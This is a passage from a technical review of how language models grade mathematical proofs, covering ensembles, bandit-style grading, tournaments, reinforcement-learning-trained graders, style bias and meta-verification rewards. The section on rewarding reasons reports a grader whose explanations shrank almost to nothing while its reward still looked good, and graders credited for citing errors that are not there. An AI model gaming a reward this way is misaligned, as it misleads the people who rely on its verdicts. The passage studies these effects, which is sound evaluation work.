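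The real pattern is probably less regular, and with 94 proofs a change of a few percentage points is only a few proofs. But Naik and colleagues saw similar behaviour in Qwen3.5-35B and GPT-OSS-120B. The share of proofs on which all the runs agreed fell only slowly as the number of runs increased from one to seven.

Anyone planning to use repeated verdicts can run the grader eight times on a set of labelled proofs and count the invalid ones it accepts every time. No rule for combining the verdicts can reject those proofs without also rejecting every valid one.

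### Varying the prompt or the model

Repeated verdicts help more if they are wrong on different proofs. Naik and colleagues tried to achieve this in April 2026 by calling the same model 12 times. They ran a general grading prompt five times and seven specialised prompts once each, including one that checks whether each theorem's conditions hold. The proof passes if at least eight of the 12 verdicts are "correct".

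With this threshold, neither group of calls can pass a proof alone. A proof accepted by all five general calls still needs at least three specialised calls to accept it, and one accepted by all seven specialised calls still needs at least one general call. Five rejections are enough to fail a proof, so it fails if all five runs of the general prompt reject it.

Claude Code found the prompts and threshold by testing combinations on GPT-OSS-120B. The ensemble improved all four open-weight models in the study, raising balanced accuracy by up to 9.1% and self-consistency by up to 15.9%. On ProofBench, the share of proofs on which three runs of Qwen3.5-35B agreed rose from 76.8% to 92.0%. The search used proofs from IMO-GradingBench, so results on that benchmark may be inflated, but the gains also appeared on the other two test sets.

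On Qwen3.5-35B and GPT-OSS-120B, 12 runs of the best single prompt did worse on both measures, even though the team chose the most favourable threshold afterwards. Repeating a prompt doesn't catch the errors it consistently misses, and the final verdict often flips when a proof's acceptance rate is close to the threshold. For example, if a grader accepts a proof two-thirds of the time, 12 independent runs reach a threshold of eight acceptances only 63% of the time.

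Another option is to combine different models. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, August 2026) tested three cheap open-weight graders on all 1,000 solutions in IMO-GradingBench. Each grader received a reference solution, and a score of 6 or 7 counted as a pass. The last column below follows from the precision, the recall and the share of valid proofs (34%).

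| Grader or rule | Precision | Recall | Invalid proofs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 81.5% | 81.2% | 10% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71.6% | 88.9% | 18% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 64.0% | 95.3% | 28% |
| Majority of the three | 74.4% | 91.2% | 16% |
| All three must pass | 85.5% | 77.7% | 7% |

Even different models make many of the same mistakes. About 45 of the 659 invalid proofs were accepted by all three models, compared with roughly three if their errors had been independent. Some of the 45 may be borderline proofs or labelling errors, but such cases would have to be very common to explain the whole difference.

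All five rows have a separation of 2.1 to 2.3 standard deviations under the bell-curve model, so changing the voting rule mostly changed how strict the combined grader was. Grayzel predicted that unanimity would have the best overall agreement with human verdicts on 600 proofs set aside from the earlier exploration, but it tied with the other combinations. Its precision was still higher on those proofs, at 86.1% compared with 77.6% for the majority vote. Unanimity also varied less from run to run than the individual graders did.

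The clearest advantage was price. GPT-OSS-120B cost $0.0016 per proof in May 2026, and all three graders together cost just under a cent, compared with 16 cents for Claude Opus 4.7. On a sample of 200 proofs, Opus and the majority vote each matched the human pass-or-fail verdict 85.5% of the time. These results may not carry over to proofs without a reference solution, where the grader has more to work out.

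Combining a good grader with other models can also make the results worse. When Mahdavi and colleagues averaged the scores of several models to choose among proofs, the average generally did no better than the best single model in the group. The exception was a group that included a small model trained on the Open Proof Corpus, the source of the test problems.

### Choosing a grade with a bandit rule

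Ospanov and colleagues built MABGrader to grade proofs from 0 to 7. It has the model argue for every possible grade before choosing one. The method borrows from the "multi-armed bandit" problem, in which a gambler tries to find the best of several slot machines without wasting too many plays on the others. MABGrader treats each grade as a machine and each rating of how fair that grade seems as a play.

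1. The model writes a justification for each of the eight grades.
2. The same model, under a different prompt, rates the fairness of each grade from 1 to 5. The system rescales the rating to run from 0 to 1.
3. The system picks the next grade to rate by computing a priority for each one: average rating + *c*√(2 ln *t* / *N*). Here *t* is the round, *N* is the number of times the model has already rated that grade, and *c* controls how much the system explores.
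4. The model rates the chosen grade again, and the cycle repeats.

The square-root term is larger for grades with few ratings, so one unlucky rating doesn't rule a grade out. Suppose each grade has been rated once, with grade 2 receiving 0.75, grade 5 receiving 0.5 and the others less. With *c* = 0.25, the value used in the main tests, grade 2 has the highest priority in round 9. If its new rating is 0.25, its average falls to 0.5 and its priority in round 10 is 0.88. Grade 5 has the same average but only one rating, so its priority is 1.04 and the system rates it next.

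The team compared MABGrader, run for 16 rounds, with the most common of 16 grades from the ProofGrader prompt on the 48 human-made solutions in Trojan-Bench. Both methods were given the reference solution and the marking scheme.

| Model | Kappa, most common grade | Kappa, MABGrader | Bias, most common grade | Bias, MABGrader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.66 | 0.66 | −0.71 | −0.60 |
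| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.46 | 0.63 | +1.33 | +0.34 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.41 | 0.57 | +1.89 | −0.98 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.27 | 0.35 | +2.21 | +0.20 |

MABGrader helped the three generous graders but made no difference to the best one. Arguing for low grades as well as high ones may counteract the tendency to give marks for anything that resembles the reference. Kimi K2.5 was still not a good grader, because although its average bias almost vanished, its root-mean-square error was 2.65 points.

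The same model produces the fairness ratings and the justifications, so an error that the model can't detect will probably affect neither. The method also needs a reference solution and a marking scheme, so it can't be used for most new mathematics.

### Comparing proofs side by side

Choosing among several proofs is in some ways easier than grading one. A grader that is too strict or too lenient can still rank them correctly, and it needs to find only one valid proof. For problems with a final answer, the usual method is to take the most common answer among the solutions. Proofs have no short answer to count, so a model has to read them.

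GenSelect gives a model several candidate solutions in one prompt and asks it to compare them and pick the best. An early version appears in *AIMO-2 Winning Solution* (2025), which describes NVIDIA's work on problems with final answers. The team found that prompting alone gave a modest gain over majority voting. To train models for the task, they built groups of 2 to 16 solutions, with at least one correct and one incorrect solution in each, and had QwQ-32B pick from them.

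*GenSelect* (2025) used summaries of the candidates and reports no significant benefit from showing the full reasoning instead. That result may not apply to proofs, where a summary can leave out the detail that contains the fatal error.

*Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train small models to choose among candidate solutions. It argues that selecting a candidate is easier to train than merging them into a new one. Researchers can label all the candidates in advance, but they would have to check each merged solution after it is generated.

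In *AIMO-2 Winning Solution*, selection became unstable with more than 32 candidate solutions because they no longer fit into one prompt. Larger pools need a tournament, which usually compares two proofs at a time.

A knockout tournament eliminates one proof per comparison, so it needs only *n* − 1 comparisons for *n* proofs, but one wrong decision can eliminate the best proof. If a pool of eight contains one valid proof and the model has an 80% chance of picking it in each comparison, the proof wins all three rounds 51% of the time. In a pool of 256, it has to win eight rounds, which happens only 17% of the time.

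An all-pairs tournament compares every proof with every other one and picks the one with the most wins, so a valid proof can lose a comparison and still come first. This takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons for *n* proofs, or 28 for eight proofs and 120 for 16.

### Tournaments or average grades

Dekoninck and colleagues found that tournaments worked clearly better than grading. They had o4-mini write eight proofs for each of 60 problems and then choose among them. Human judges marked all the proofs, this time without seeing o4-mini's summaries of possible errors.

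A proof picked at random was valid 26% of the time. Grading the proofs and picking a top-scoring one raised this to about 36%, whether the grades were simple verdicts or scores from 0 to 7. A knockout tournament reached about 44%. A Swiss tournament, in which proofs keep competing after a loss, did best at 47%. It selected the proof with the highest strength as estimated by the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each proof a strength *s* and assumes that proof *i* beats proof *j* with probability *sᵢ*/(*sᵢ* + *sⱼ*).

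With eight candidate proofs, the knockout needs seven comparisons and grading each proof once needs eight judgements, so the knockout's advantage over grading doesn't come from making more judgements. Grading also stopped improving after about five candidates, while the tournaments kept improving with more.

Ma and colleagues found the opposite on their 29 ProofBench problems with 16 proofs each, where grading from 0 to 7 beat a GenSelect tournament.

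Mahdavi and colleagues compared grading with all-pairs tournaments on both sets of problems, using GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507. For grading, they averaged 32 judgements per proof. They repeated everything eight times and found that the better method depended on the model and the set of problems. Scores from 0 to 7 did not consistently beat simple verdicts at finding a valid proof, but they were better at finding the least flawed proof when none was valid.

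The smaller test set can't distinguish methods with similar success rates, because any two methods can differ only on the 14 problems that have a proof worth at least 6 points. Repeating the selection eight times reduces the randomness in the model's choices but adds no new problems. On the larger set, the 11-point gap that Dekoninck and colleagues found between grading and the best tournament amounts to six or seven problems. But they confirmed the Swiss tournament's advantage on a wider set of 134 problems, where it raised the success rate by 17 points over a random choice.

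Mahdavi and colleagues also gave grading more computation than the tournament. With eight proofs, grading each one 32 times takes 256 calls, while the tournament takes 28. With 16 proofs, the totals are 512 and 120. An equal result with fewer calls favours tournaments when computation is limited. But grading calls can all run at once, and a low top score is a sign that the whole pool may be bad, whereas a tournament picks a winner even if every proof is invalid.

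### A knockout followed by grading

For large pools, Mahdavi and colleagues combined the two methods. A knockout first reduces the pool to a few finalists. The grader then judges each finalist many times, and the proof with the highest average wins. They tried this with 256 proofs, 16 finalists and 32 judgements per finalist. The table compares the number of selection calls this method needs with the numbers for the alternatives.

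| Method | Comparisons | Judgements | Total calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knockout, then grading | 240 | 512 | 752 |
| Knockout only | 255 | 0 | 255 |
| Grading every proof 32 times | 0 | 8,192 | 8,192 |
| All pairs | 32,640 | 0 | 32,640 |

The combined method takes about an eleventh as much compute as grading every proof and about a forty-third as much as comparing all pairs. Writing the 256 proofs adds the same amount to each method. A valid proof has to win only four knockout rounds to reach the final 16, compared with eight rounds to win a full knockout. If it had an 80% chance of winning each comparison, it would have a 41% chance of reaching the final 16.

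With GPT-OSS-120B as both writer and selector, the method answered every AIME 2025 problem correctly in all eight runs. On Challenge-19, it clearly beat majority voting and did at least as well as GenSelect alone. GPT-OSS-120B can solve every Challenge-19 problem some of the time, so a large pool will usually contain a right answer. But both tests check only the final answer, not the argument.

The evidence on proofs comes from a single problem, problem 2 of the 2025 USAMO, which the team chose because GPT-OSS-120B could only just solve it. The combined method selected a correct proof half the time, while a GenSelect baseline without the extra computation never did. This shows that extra computation can help on a problem of the right difficulty, but it doesn't separate the effect of the larger pool of proofs from that of the selection method.

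### Selecting for the grader's mistakes

A larger pool of candidate proofs is more likely to contain a valid proof, but also more likely to contain an invalid one that the grader overrates. Choosing the proof with the highest grade favours both.

Finalists are worth grading repeatedly because some proofs are overrated only by chance. Suppose 256 proofs all deserve 2 points, and the error in a single grade follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest grade will be about 4.8 on average, because the largest of 256 such errors is usually about 2.8 standard deviations. Averaging 32 independent grades per proof divides the standard deviation of the error by √32, so the highest average falls to about 2.5.

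Other invalid proofs get high grades every time because they contain an error that the grader doesn't detect, so averaging doesn't lower their grades. In the table below, 1% of a writer's proofs are valid and another 3% are invalid in ways the grader doesn't detect. The grader gives all of these the top grade and every other proof a lower one, and breaks ties at random.

| Proofs in pool | Picks a valid proof | Picks an invalid proof with top marks | Picks a valid proof with a perfect grader |
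|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7% | 21% | 8% |
| 32 | 18% | 55% | 28% |
| 256 | 25% | 75% | 92% |

Increasing the pool from eight proofs to 256 more than triples the success rate. But the success rate can't rise above 25%, however many proofs the writer produces, because three of every four proofs with top marks are invalid. The chance of selecting a convincing invalid proof also rises, from 21% to 75%. If the grader scored these invalid proofs slightly higher than valid ones, a larger pool could lower the success rate.

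A tournament has the same weakness if the model consistently prefers a deceptive proof. The winner's grade is also poor evidence that it is valid, because the process selected it for a high grade. Someone has to check the winner independently, and using a stronger model for this may not be enough. The seven invalid proofs that GPT-5 accepted in the test by Mahdavi and colleagues came from these selection experiments and were written by much weaker GPT-OSS models.

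## Training a grader with reinforcement learning: what improves and what does not

Training can change a grader's verdicts without a new prompt, a marking scheme or repeated runs. Mahdavi and colleagues trained a grader to match human verdicts, and it then scored much higher at grading proofs. On problems with known answers, training mostly made it accept fewer solutions, both correct and incorrect.

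### The NVIDIA experiment

The team trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 using about 3,000 human-labelled proofs from the Open Proof Corpus, with 277 of them set aside to track progress. They chose a fairly weak model because they thought the labels were too noisy to improve a model as strong as GPT-OSS-120B by much.

The training algorithm was DAPO, a variant of GRPO. DAPO gives every token the same weight in an update, so long outputs count for more than they do in GRPO, which gives every output for a prompt the same total weight. DAPO also normally skips prompts on which every output earns the same reward.

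Each update used 64 proofs and 16 judgements of each, or 1,024 judgements in all. At that rate, one pass through the training proofs takes a little over 40 updates. The reward depended only on the verdict. A judgement could run to 16,384 tokens, with no penalty for length. The team used 128 Nvidia H100 chips.

One grader was trained with the OPC prompt and another with the stricter GIMO prompt. The table shows results for the majority vote of five verdicts, averaged over 32 runs. On Challenge-19, precision and recall are measured only against whether the final answer is right.

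| Prompt | Arena precision | Arena recall | Arena F1 | Bench precision | Bench recall | Bench F1 | Challenge-19 precision | Challenge-19 recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPC, untrained | 22.9 | 100.0 | 37.2 | 39.2 | 91.1 | 54.8 | 60.4 | 67.4 |
| OPC, trained | 54.0 | 94.6 | 68.8 | 73.7 | 66.2 | 69.7 | 62.6 | 17.2 |
| GIMO, untrained | 57.6 | 87.1 | 69.3 | 75.8 | 55.8 | 64.3 | 64.9 | 15.5 |
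| GIMO, trained | 49.7 | 95.8 | 65.4 | – | – | – | 66.3 | 22.7 |

On VerProofArena, training with the OPC prompt cut false acceptances by about three-quarters and made the grader reject only another 5% of the valid proofs. But the untrained model had about the same F1 with the GIMO prompt, so changing the prompt would have improved F1 about as much as training did.

Training did better on VerProofBench, where the trained OPC grader had an F1 of 69.7, compared with 64.3 for untrained GIMO. The trained grader accepted 66% of the valid proofs and about 7% of the invalid ones, while GIMO accepted 56% and 5%. GPT-OSS-120B scored higher than both, with an F1 of 76.0 and no extra training.

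Greater strictness accounts for roughly nine of the 15 F1 points gained on VerProofBench, and better discrimination between valid and invalid proofs for the other six. These estimates come from the bell-curve model, under which the separation between valid and invalid proofs rose from 1.6 standard deviations to 1.9. If the separation had stayed at 1.6 and the grader had only become strict enough to accept 66% of the valid proofs, its F1 would have risen from 55 to about 64.

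With the OPC prompt, the grader's average judgement was also shorter after training, by 17% on VerProofArena, 24% on VerProofBench and 29% on Challenge-19, so the improvement didn't come from longer checking. This doesn't prove that the grader checked less carefully, because it can reject a proof in fewer words once it has found one fault.

### Why the two prompts gave similar results

Before training, F1 on VerProofArena was 32 points higher with GIMO than with OPC. After training, it was about three points lower with GIMO than with OPC.

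Training brought the two graders closer together in leniency. For every valid proof in the set, the OPC grader accepted about 3.4 invalid ones before training and 0.8 afterwards. The GIMO grader became more lenient, going from about 0.6 to 1.0. Both were rewarded for matching the same human labels, and the corpus's judges had passed any proof worth 5 points or more. The graders probably learned that pass mark from the labels, regardless of the instructions about rigour in their prompts.

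Mahdavi and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning reduces prompt sensitivity from the finding that two training runs with different prompts produced similar graders. They didn't change a trained grader's prompt to test whether it still follows instructions about the standard of proof. A grader that ignores those instructions would help someone who wants consistent verdicts but hinder someone who needs a stricter standard than the corpus's.

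### Working through Challenge-19

Challenge-19 has equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong answers to each problem, so precision and recall are enough to work out how many wrong solutions a grader accepts. Take 100 solutions of each kind. The untrained OPC grader accepts 67.4 of the right ones. These make up 60.4% of everything it accepts, so the number of wrong ones is

67.4 × (39.6 ÷ 60.4) ≈ 44.

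The same calculation gives the other rows.

| Grader | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPC, untrained | 67% | 44% | 62% |
| OPC, trained | 17% | 10% | 53% |
| GIMO, untrained | 16% | 8% | 54% |
| GIMO, trained | 23% | 12% | 56% |

The share of wrong answers accepted fell from 44% to 10%, but the grader also stopped accepting three-quarters of the right answers. Its balanced accuracy fell to 53%, where random guessing would score 50%. Untrained GIMO's results were nearly the same.

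The trained OPC grader withdrew about 84 of its 111 acceptances. Of those solutions, 50 had right answers and 34 had wrong ones. The share with right answers, 60%, was almost exactly the same as among all the solutions it had accepted before. The grader kept 17 solutions with right answers and 10 with wrong ones, and it would have kept about 17 and 11 if it had withdrawn three-quarters of its acceptances at random.

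The two-point rise in precision is smaller than the standard deviation between runs (3.6 points after training), and the team treats it as no improvement. However, an average over 32 runs varies less than a single run, so the rise may not be due to chance on these solutions. The stronger reasons to discount it are that it is small and that there were few problems.

### Strictness, style or better mathematics

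The first possible explanation is that training only made the grader stricter. This fits the drop in acceptances on all three test sets, but the Challenge-19 results are worse than we would expect from strictness alone. Under the bell-curve model, raising the untrained grader's cut-off until it accepted only 17% of the right answers should have given a precision of about 74%. The trained grader's precision was 63%, and its separation between right and wrong answers fell from 0.6 standard deviations to 0.3. Strictness also can't explain the better separation on VerProofBench.

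The trained grader accepted only a slightly larger share of the solutions with right answers than of those with wrong ones, which suggests that its VerProofBench result didn't come from being better at finding errors. The test is hard, but GPT-OSS-120B, with the same prompt and no extra training, accepted about 50% of the solutions with right answers and 8% of those with wrong ones. However, GPT-OSS-120B could sometimes solve these problems itself, so it may have compared answers instead of checking arguments.

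The third explanation, that the grader relies on style or procedure, fits the numbers best. If training taught the grader to look for missing justifications, that would help on olympiad proofs, where experts take off points for gaps. It would help much less on Challenge-19, because the same two models wrote both the solutions with right answers and those with wrong ones. A wrong solution there can be as thorough as a right one and still contain an algebra error.

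Mahdavi and colleagues hypothesize that the trained grader got better at spotting an "incorrect style of proofs such as missing justifications" and became better calibrated. In their abstract, they go further and say that current models "often reward stylistic or procedural correctness rather than mathematical validity". The experiment doesn't establish that, because they never varied a proof's style while keeping its validity fixed.

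The word "style" is also too broad. Numbered headings and a confident tone don't affect whether a proof is valid, but a missing justification sometimes does, as in the proof that checks three sums of odd numbers and assumes the pattern continues. A grader that learns to reject such proofs has learned some mathematics, even if it still misses errors in calculation.

### Right answers with faulty arguments

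Challenge-19 may understate the trained grader's accuracy at judging proofs, because some of the 50 right answers the grader stopped accepting may have rested on bad reasoning and deserved rejection. Its balanced accuracy could be higher than 53% if measured against proof validity.

The objection doesn't help with precision, because at least 37% of the solutions that the trained grader accepted had wrong answers.

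The table estimates how much faulty arguments could change the comparison before and after training, depending on what share of the solutions with right answers have valid arguments. The estimates assume that a grader accepts an invalid solution equally often whether its answer is right or wrong. Under this assumption, the untrained OPC grader accepts 44% of all invalid solutions and the trained one accepts 10%.

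| Right answers with valid arguments | Valid accepted, untrained | Valid accepted, trained | Separation, untrained | Separation, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 67% | 17% | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 80% | 73% | 19% | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 60% | 83% | 22% | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| 45% | 96% | 26% | 1.9 | 0.6 |

The separation falls by about half or more in every row. Under this assumption, the share of valid arguments can't be much below 42%, because a much lower share would mean that the untrained grader accepted more than 100% of the valid solutions.

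The assumption could be wrong in a way that favours training. Some solutions with right answers may have visible gaps, while some with wrong answers may be complete except for one error that is hard to spot. A grader trained to notice gaps would then correctly reject the first kind more often. To find out, experts would have to read a sample of the right answers that the grader accepted before training and rejected afterwards. If most have serious gaps, training improved the grader in a way that checking final answers can't measure.

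### Training with a marking scheme

Mahdavi and colleagues also trained Qwen3-30B with a marking scheme or a reference solution in the prompt, and tested these versions with a marking scheme. All rows below use the OPC prompt.

| Training | Context in the test | Arena F1 | Bench precision | Bench recall | Bench F1 | Challenge-19 precision | Challenge-19 recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Scheme | 39.3 | 60.8 | 84.7 | 70.8 | 92.3 | 77.5 |
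| Without context | None | 68.8 | 73.7 | 66.2 | 69.7 | 62.6 | 17.2 |
| With scheme | Scheme | 56.7 | 77.2 | 75.9 | 76.5 | 98.2 | 50.0 |
| With reference | Scheme | 56.0 | 75.8 | 76.2 | 76.0 | 98.1 | 49.1 |
| Without context | Scheme | 73.4 | 86.7 | 59.0 | 70.2 | 99.3 | 21.3 |

On VerProofBench, giving the untrained model a scheme raised its F1 slightly more than training did, and doing both worked better than either alone. The three trained graders given a scheme in the test each had a separation of about 2.2 standard deviations, compared with 2.0 for the scheme alone and 1.9 for training alone. These three differed mainly in strictness, and the one trained without context rejected the most proofs.

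That grader also had the highest F1 on VerProofArena, which surprised the team. During training, a scheme or reference solution had raised accuracy on the 277 held-out proofs by 2 to 3%. But on VerProofArena, the graders trained with one were too lenient. They accepted about 99% of the valid proofs, but only about 40% of the proofs they accepted were valid. GPT-OSS-120B had written the training schemes from the corpus's reference solutions, so these graders may have learned to depend on schemes of that kind, though the team didn't test this.

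The near-perfect precision on Challenge-19 again comes mostly from comparing numbers, since the "scheme" there is the expected answer. Recall is more informative. Given the expected answers, the grader trained without context still rejected 79% of solutions whose answers were correct, while the untrained model rejected only 23%. The trained grader had rejected 83% without seeing the expected answers, so uncertainty about the answer explains very little of its strictness. It was rejecting solutions for their arguments or their presentation.

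### What other trained graders add

Mahdavi and colleagues expected real gains in mathematical checking to require more training and harder proofs. Two teams have since trained graders on larger training sets. Others changed the reward. Kong and colleagues, for example, scored the explanation as well as the verdict, and *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) rewarded closeness to an expert's score.

*ProofVerifier* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) kept the reward for verdicts but used 20,904 labelled proofs in many styles. Four models wrote proofs from scratch, reworded reference solutions or filled in steps that the team had hidden. Three models then gave each proof five verdicts in total, and the team kept only the proofs on which all five agreed. People checked samples from each combination of source, method and writer, and the team discarded any combination that failed. In the remaining combinations,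 the models' labels matched human judgement 94.3% of the time on average.

The team trained versions of DeepSeek-R1-0528-distill-Qwen3 in three sizes. On 238 proofs with two human labels each, accuracy rose from 71.6% to 76.8% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 72.5% to 82.4% for the 32-billion-parameter model. The smallest model also gained about five points on proofs from the Open Proof Corpus and eight on ProofBench. These gains could reflect stricter grading or a better ability to tell valid proofs from invalid ones, and accuracy alone can't distinguish the two. The team notes that graders tend to be permissive early in training.

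That permissiveness can also distort training. A grader can accept a proof in a few lines, but it needs more space to explain an error. Suppose one judgement accepts a proof in 500 tokens and another rejects it in 4,000. GRPO gives each judgement half the weight in the update, so each token of the short one counts eight times as much. If the short acceptance happens to match the label, the grader quickly learns to write similar judgements. DAPO gives the short judgement only 11% of the weight, which can encourage padding. Yang and colleagues combine the two rules, with 60% of the weight on GRPO's, so the short judgement gets about 34%.

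Rewarding only the verdict also allows the grader's writing to deteriorate, because a judgement full of repetition or abrupt conclusions can still end with the right verdict. In the failed runs that the team inspected, severe deterioration often followed within 5 to 10 updates of the first odd passages. The team added a second model that withholds the reward from malformed text. This model doesn't check the mathematics, so a fluent but mistaken explanation still earns a reward if its verdict is right.

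*LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) based its labels more directly on the mathematics by using Lean to check each step. Claude Sonnet 5 or Claude Opus 4.8 wrote each proof in numbered sentences and paired every sentence with a formal step for Lean to check. Sentences before the first failure were labelled correct and the rest incorrect, after another model call had screened out failures caused only by syntax. This produced 10,634 labelled proofs without any human labelling. The trained grader reads only the ordinary sentences, and its reward depends on both its step labels and its verdict.

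The team trained Qwen3-4B for 500 updates on this set. For comparison, they trained the same model on PRM800K, a large set of human-labelled solution steps, and on solving problems with known answers. The table gives balanced accuracy on two sets of proofs.

| Training | Hard2Verify | IMO-GradingBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.1% | 53.8% |
| Solving problems with known answers | 33.6% | 52.4% |
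| PRM800K | 63.1% | 57.0% |
| LeanPRM | 72.8% | 66.4% |

Practice at solving problems did not make the model a better grader. The gain on Hard2Verify is probably inflated, because the untrained model scored well below the 50% that guessing would score. Responses that a program couldn't read counted as wrong, so the model may have partly learned to follow the output format. But PRM800K training taught the same format, and the LeanPRM grader still scored almost ten points higher.

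Balanced accuracy can also rise without the grader getting better at telling correct proofs from incorrect ones. A very lenient grader scores close to 50% even if it could rank proofs well, and it can improve just by becoming stricter. In a second test on IMO-GradingBench, the grader chooses among several proofs of one problem, so its strictness matters less. The LeanPRM grader chose correct proofs more often than a random pick and improved as the number of candidates grew, while the PRM800K grader stayed close to chance.

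So reinforcement learning can improve discrimination with suitable training data. The result may be better here partly because models from a single company wrote both the correct and the incorrect proofs, all in the same numbered format. A grader could therefore gain little by recognising the writer, unlike in the Open Proof Corpus. The team didn't test this explanation, and the two experiments also differ in model, reward and amount of training.

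The labels also have faults. Claude Opus 5 reviewed 30 flagged steps from each of the two largest classes of mathematical error and judged 13 in each class to be sound. The most common class was the unjustified assumption, so this grader may also have learned to be somewhat too strict about justification. On ProcessBench, which contains solutions to problems with final answers, training on PRM800K gave a higher score, 83.0 against 74.9. The trained model is also small, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 85.4% on IMO-GradingBench with only a prompt.

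### Evidence from proofs in different styles

The direct way to test whether a grader relies on style is to rewrite a proof without changing its argument and see whether the verdict changes. Several 2026 studies supply parts of such a test.

*Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) comes close in method to a test of whether style sways the grading of proofs. It varied the grammar, formality and non-native phrasing of answers in mathematics, programming and essay writing while keeping the content fixed. The graders, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, had instructions to ignore style. The study found large effects, but an effect on essays, where wording is part of the merit, wouldn't show that there is one on proofs. The answers were synthetic, and 20 questions per subject could easily miss a small bias. Both graders are general models without training on proofs.

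*QEDBENCH* (2026) found little sign that graders of university-level proofs favour the style of models from their own family, after adjusting for proof quality and each grader's strictness. This is evidence against one kind of style bias, but not against a style preference that all the graders share.

The same study has examples of graders rewarding procedure. One problem asked for a proof of a false statement in abstract algebra. Some proof writers attempted one by claiming that K[*x*, *y*], the ring of polynomials in two variables, is a principal ideal domain, which would mean that each of its ideals has a single generator. But a single generator for the ideal generated by *x* and *y* would have to divide both, so it would be a constant and would generate the whole ring instead. Human evaluators gave these proofs 0, but nearly every leading model gave them 0.9 out of 1. On another problem,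 graders took marks off solutions that correctly pointed out that half of the statement was false.

These graders seem to have rewarded proofs for doing what the question asked. Making the prose better or worse would not reveal this fault, so a test of style alone can't settle all of Mahdavi and colleagues' claim.

Yang and colleagues report that their trained graders became more accurate across different proof styles, but equal accuracy in two styles can hide bias. For example, a grader that favours polished proofs might wrongly accept 20% of them, wrongly reject 20% of plain ones and make no other errors, which would make it 80% accurate on both.

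Natural variation in style isn't a substitute for rewriting either, because any comparison between writers mixes their style with the errors they tend to make. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) compared correct solutions by different models and did find that most measures of quality, such as conciseness, were only weakly related to how often a model was right. Gemini 3.1 Pro's solutions were on average 3.5 times as long as they needed to be.

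### A paired test

A test that could settle the matter would change style and validity separately, using the same problems. It could go like this:

1. Take a valid proof of each problem and make an invalid copy by planting one fatal error, much as Ospanov and colleagues did for Trojan-Bench.
2. Have a model that wrote none of the proofs rewrite both copies in two styles. One version might use headings, numbered steps and formal phrases, and the other plain paragraphs. *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2026) offers a model for this, since it paraphrases proofs both freely and as numbered steps.
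3. Check that the argument is unchanged. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses a model to look for omitted arguments, added arguments and misreadings in a rewritten proof, and tells it not to judge whether the original was correct. Experts who don't know the purpose of the test should then confirm each label.
4. Run the grader on all four versions, before and after training, with the same prompt and number of votes. Include a light rewording in the same style to measure how often verdicts change by chance.

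Step 3 matters because a helpful rewriter tends to repair errors and gaps. In the proof that √2 is irrational, it may add the missing reason for "so *p* is even", and the two versions then differ in more than style. Yang and colleagues note the opposite risk, that rewording a correct proof sometimes introduces a flaw.

The three explanations predict different results. In this invented example, each figure is the percentage of proofs that the grader accepts.

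| Grader | Valid, polished | Valid, plain | Invalid, polished | Invalid, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 95 | 95 | 50 | 50 |
| After, only stricter | 70 | 70 | 13 | 13 |
| After, more reliant on style | 90 | 50 | 24 | 2 |
| After, better at mathematics | 95 | 95 | 13 | 13 |

In both the second and third rows, the grader accepts 70% of the valid proofs and 13% of the invalid ones. An ordinary test with equal numbers of polished and plain proofs would therefore give the same results for both rows, whereas the paired test shows the difference.

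A real grader would probably show a mixture, so the test needs to be large enough to measure each part. Suppose polishing a proof changes 10% of verdicts from "incorrect" to "correct" and 5% from "correct" to "incorrect". Researchers would need about 460 pairs, each from a different problem, to have an 80% chance of detecting that net shift of five points.

The planted errors should include both calculation mistakes and missing justifications. A grader that has learned only to look for gaps would then improve at catching missing justifications but not calculation mistakes. Solutions with planted errors may also be useful for training, since Ospanov and colleagues found that fine-tuning on them brought grades closer to those of experts.

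## Rewarding sound reasons as well as correct verdicts

A grader rewarded only for its verdicts can earn full credit for rejecting an invalid proof even when the error it cites isn't there. Training then reinforces the invented error along with the rejection, and the reward doesn't reveal the problem. When Yang and colleagues trained a grader with GRPO's weighting, its explanations shrank almost to nothing while its average reward still looked good.

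Rewarding sound reasons should also discourage judging by style. A grader that rejects a proof because it looks careless has to name an error, and that error may not exist. If the reward depends on the error being real, a grader that guesses from appearance receives less reward.

### The reward in DeepSeekMath-V2

The Chinese company DeepSeek published a grader trained this way in November 2025. As *DeepSeekMath-V2* explains, the grader receives the problem and the proof but no reference solution. It lists the faults it finds and then gives one of three scores: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound logic with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 for a fatal error or a severe gap. Experts scored a first set of proofs on the same scale. The initial reward was

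format reward × score reward,

where the score reward is 1 minus the distance between the grader's score and the expert's. The format reward is 1 if the response contains an analysis and a score in the required form, and 0 otherwise.

The team then added meta-verification, which checks whether the errors a grader reports exist and justify its score. Experts rated a sample of the grader's analyses 0, 0.5 or 1, and the team trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to match those ratings. A rating of 0 means that none of the reported errors holds up. A rating of 0.5 means that only some do, or that the analysis has a lesser fault, such as a score that doesn't fit the errors it lists. The full reward became

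format reward × score reward × meta-verifier's rating.

The table shows four possible analyses of the invalid proof that checks three sums of odd numbers and assumes the pattern continues. All four are in the right format, and we assume that experts gave the proof 0. The last two columns give each analysis's weight in a GRPO update if these four formed the whole group.

| Analysis | Score given | Score reward | Rating | Full reward | Weight, score reward only | Weight, full reward |
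|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
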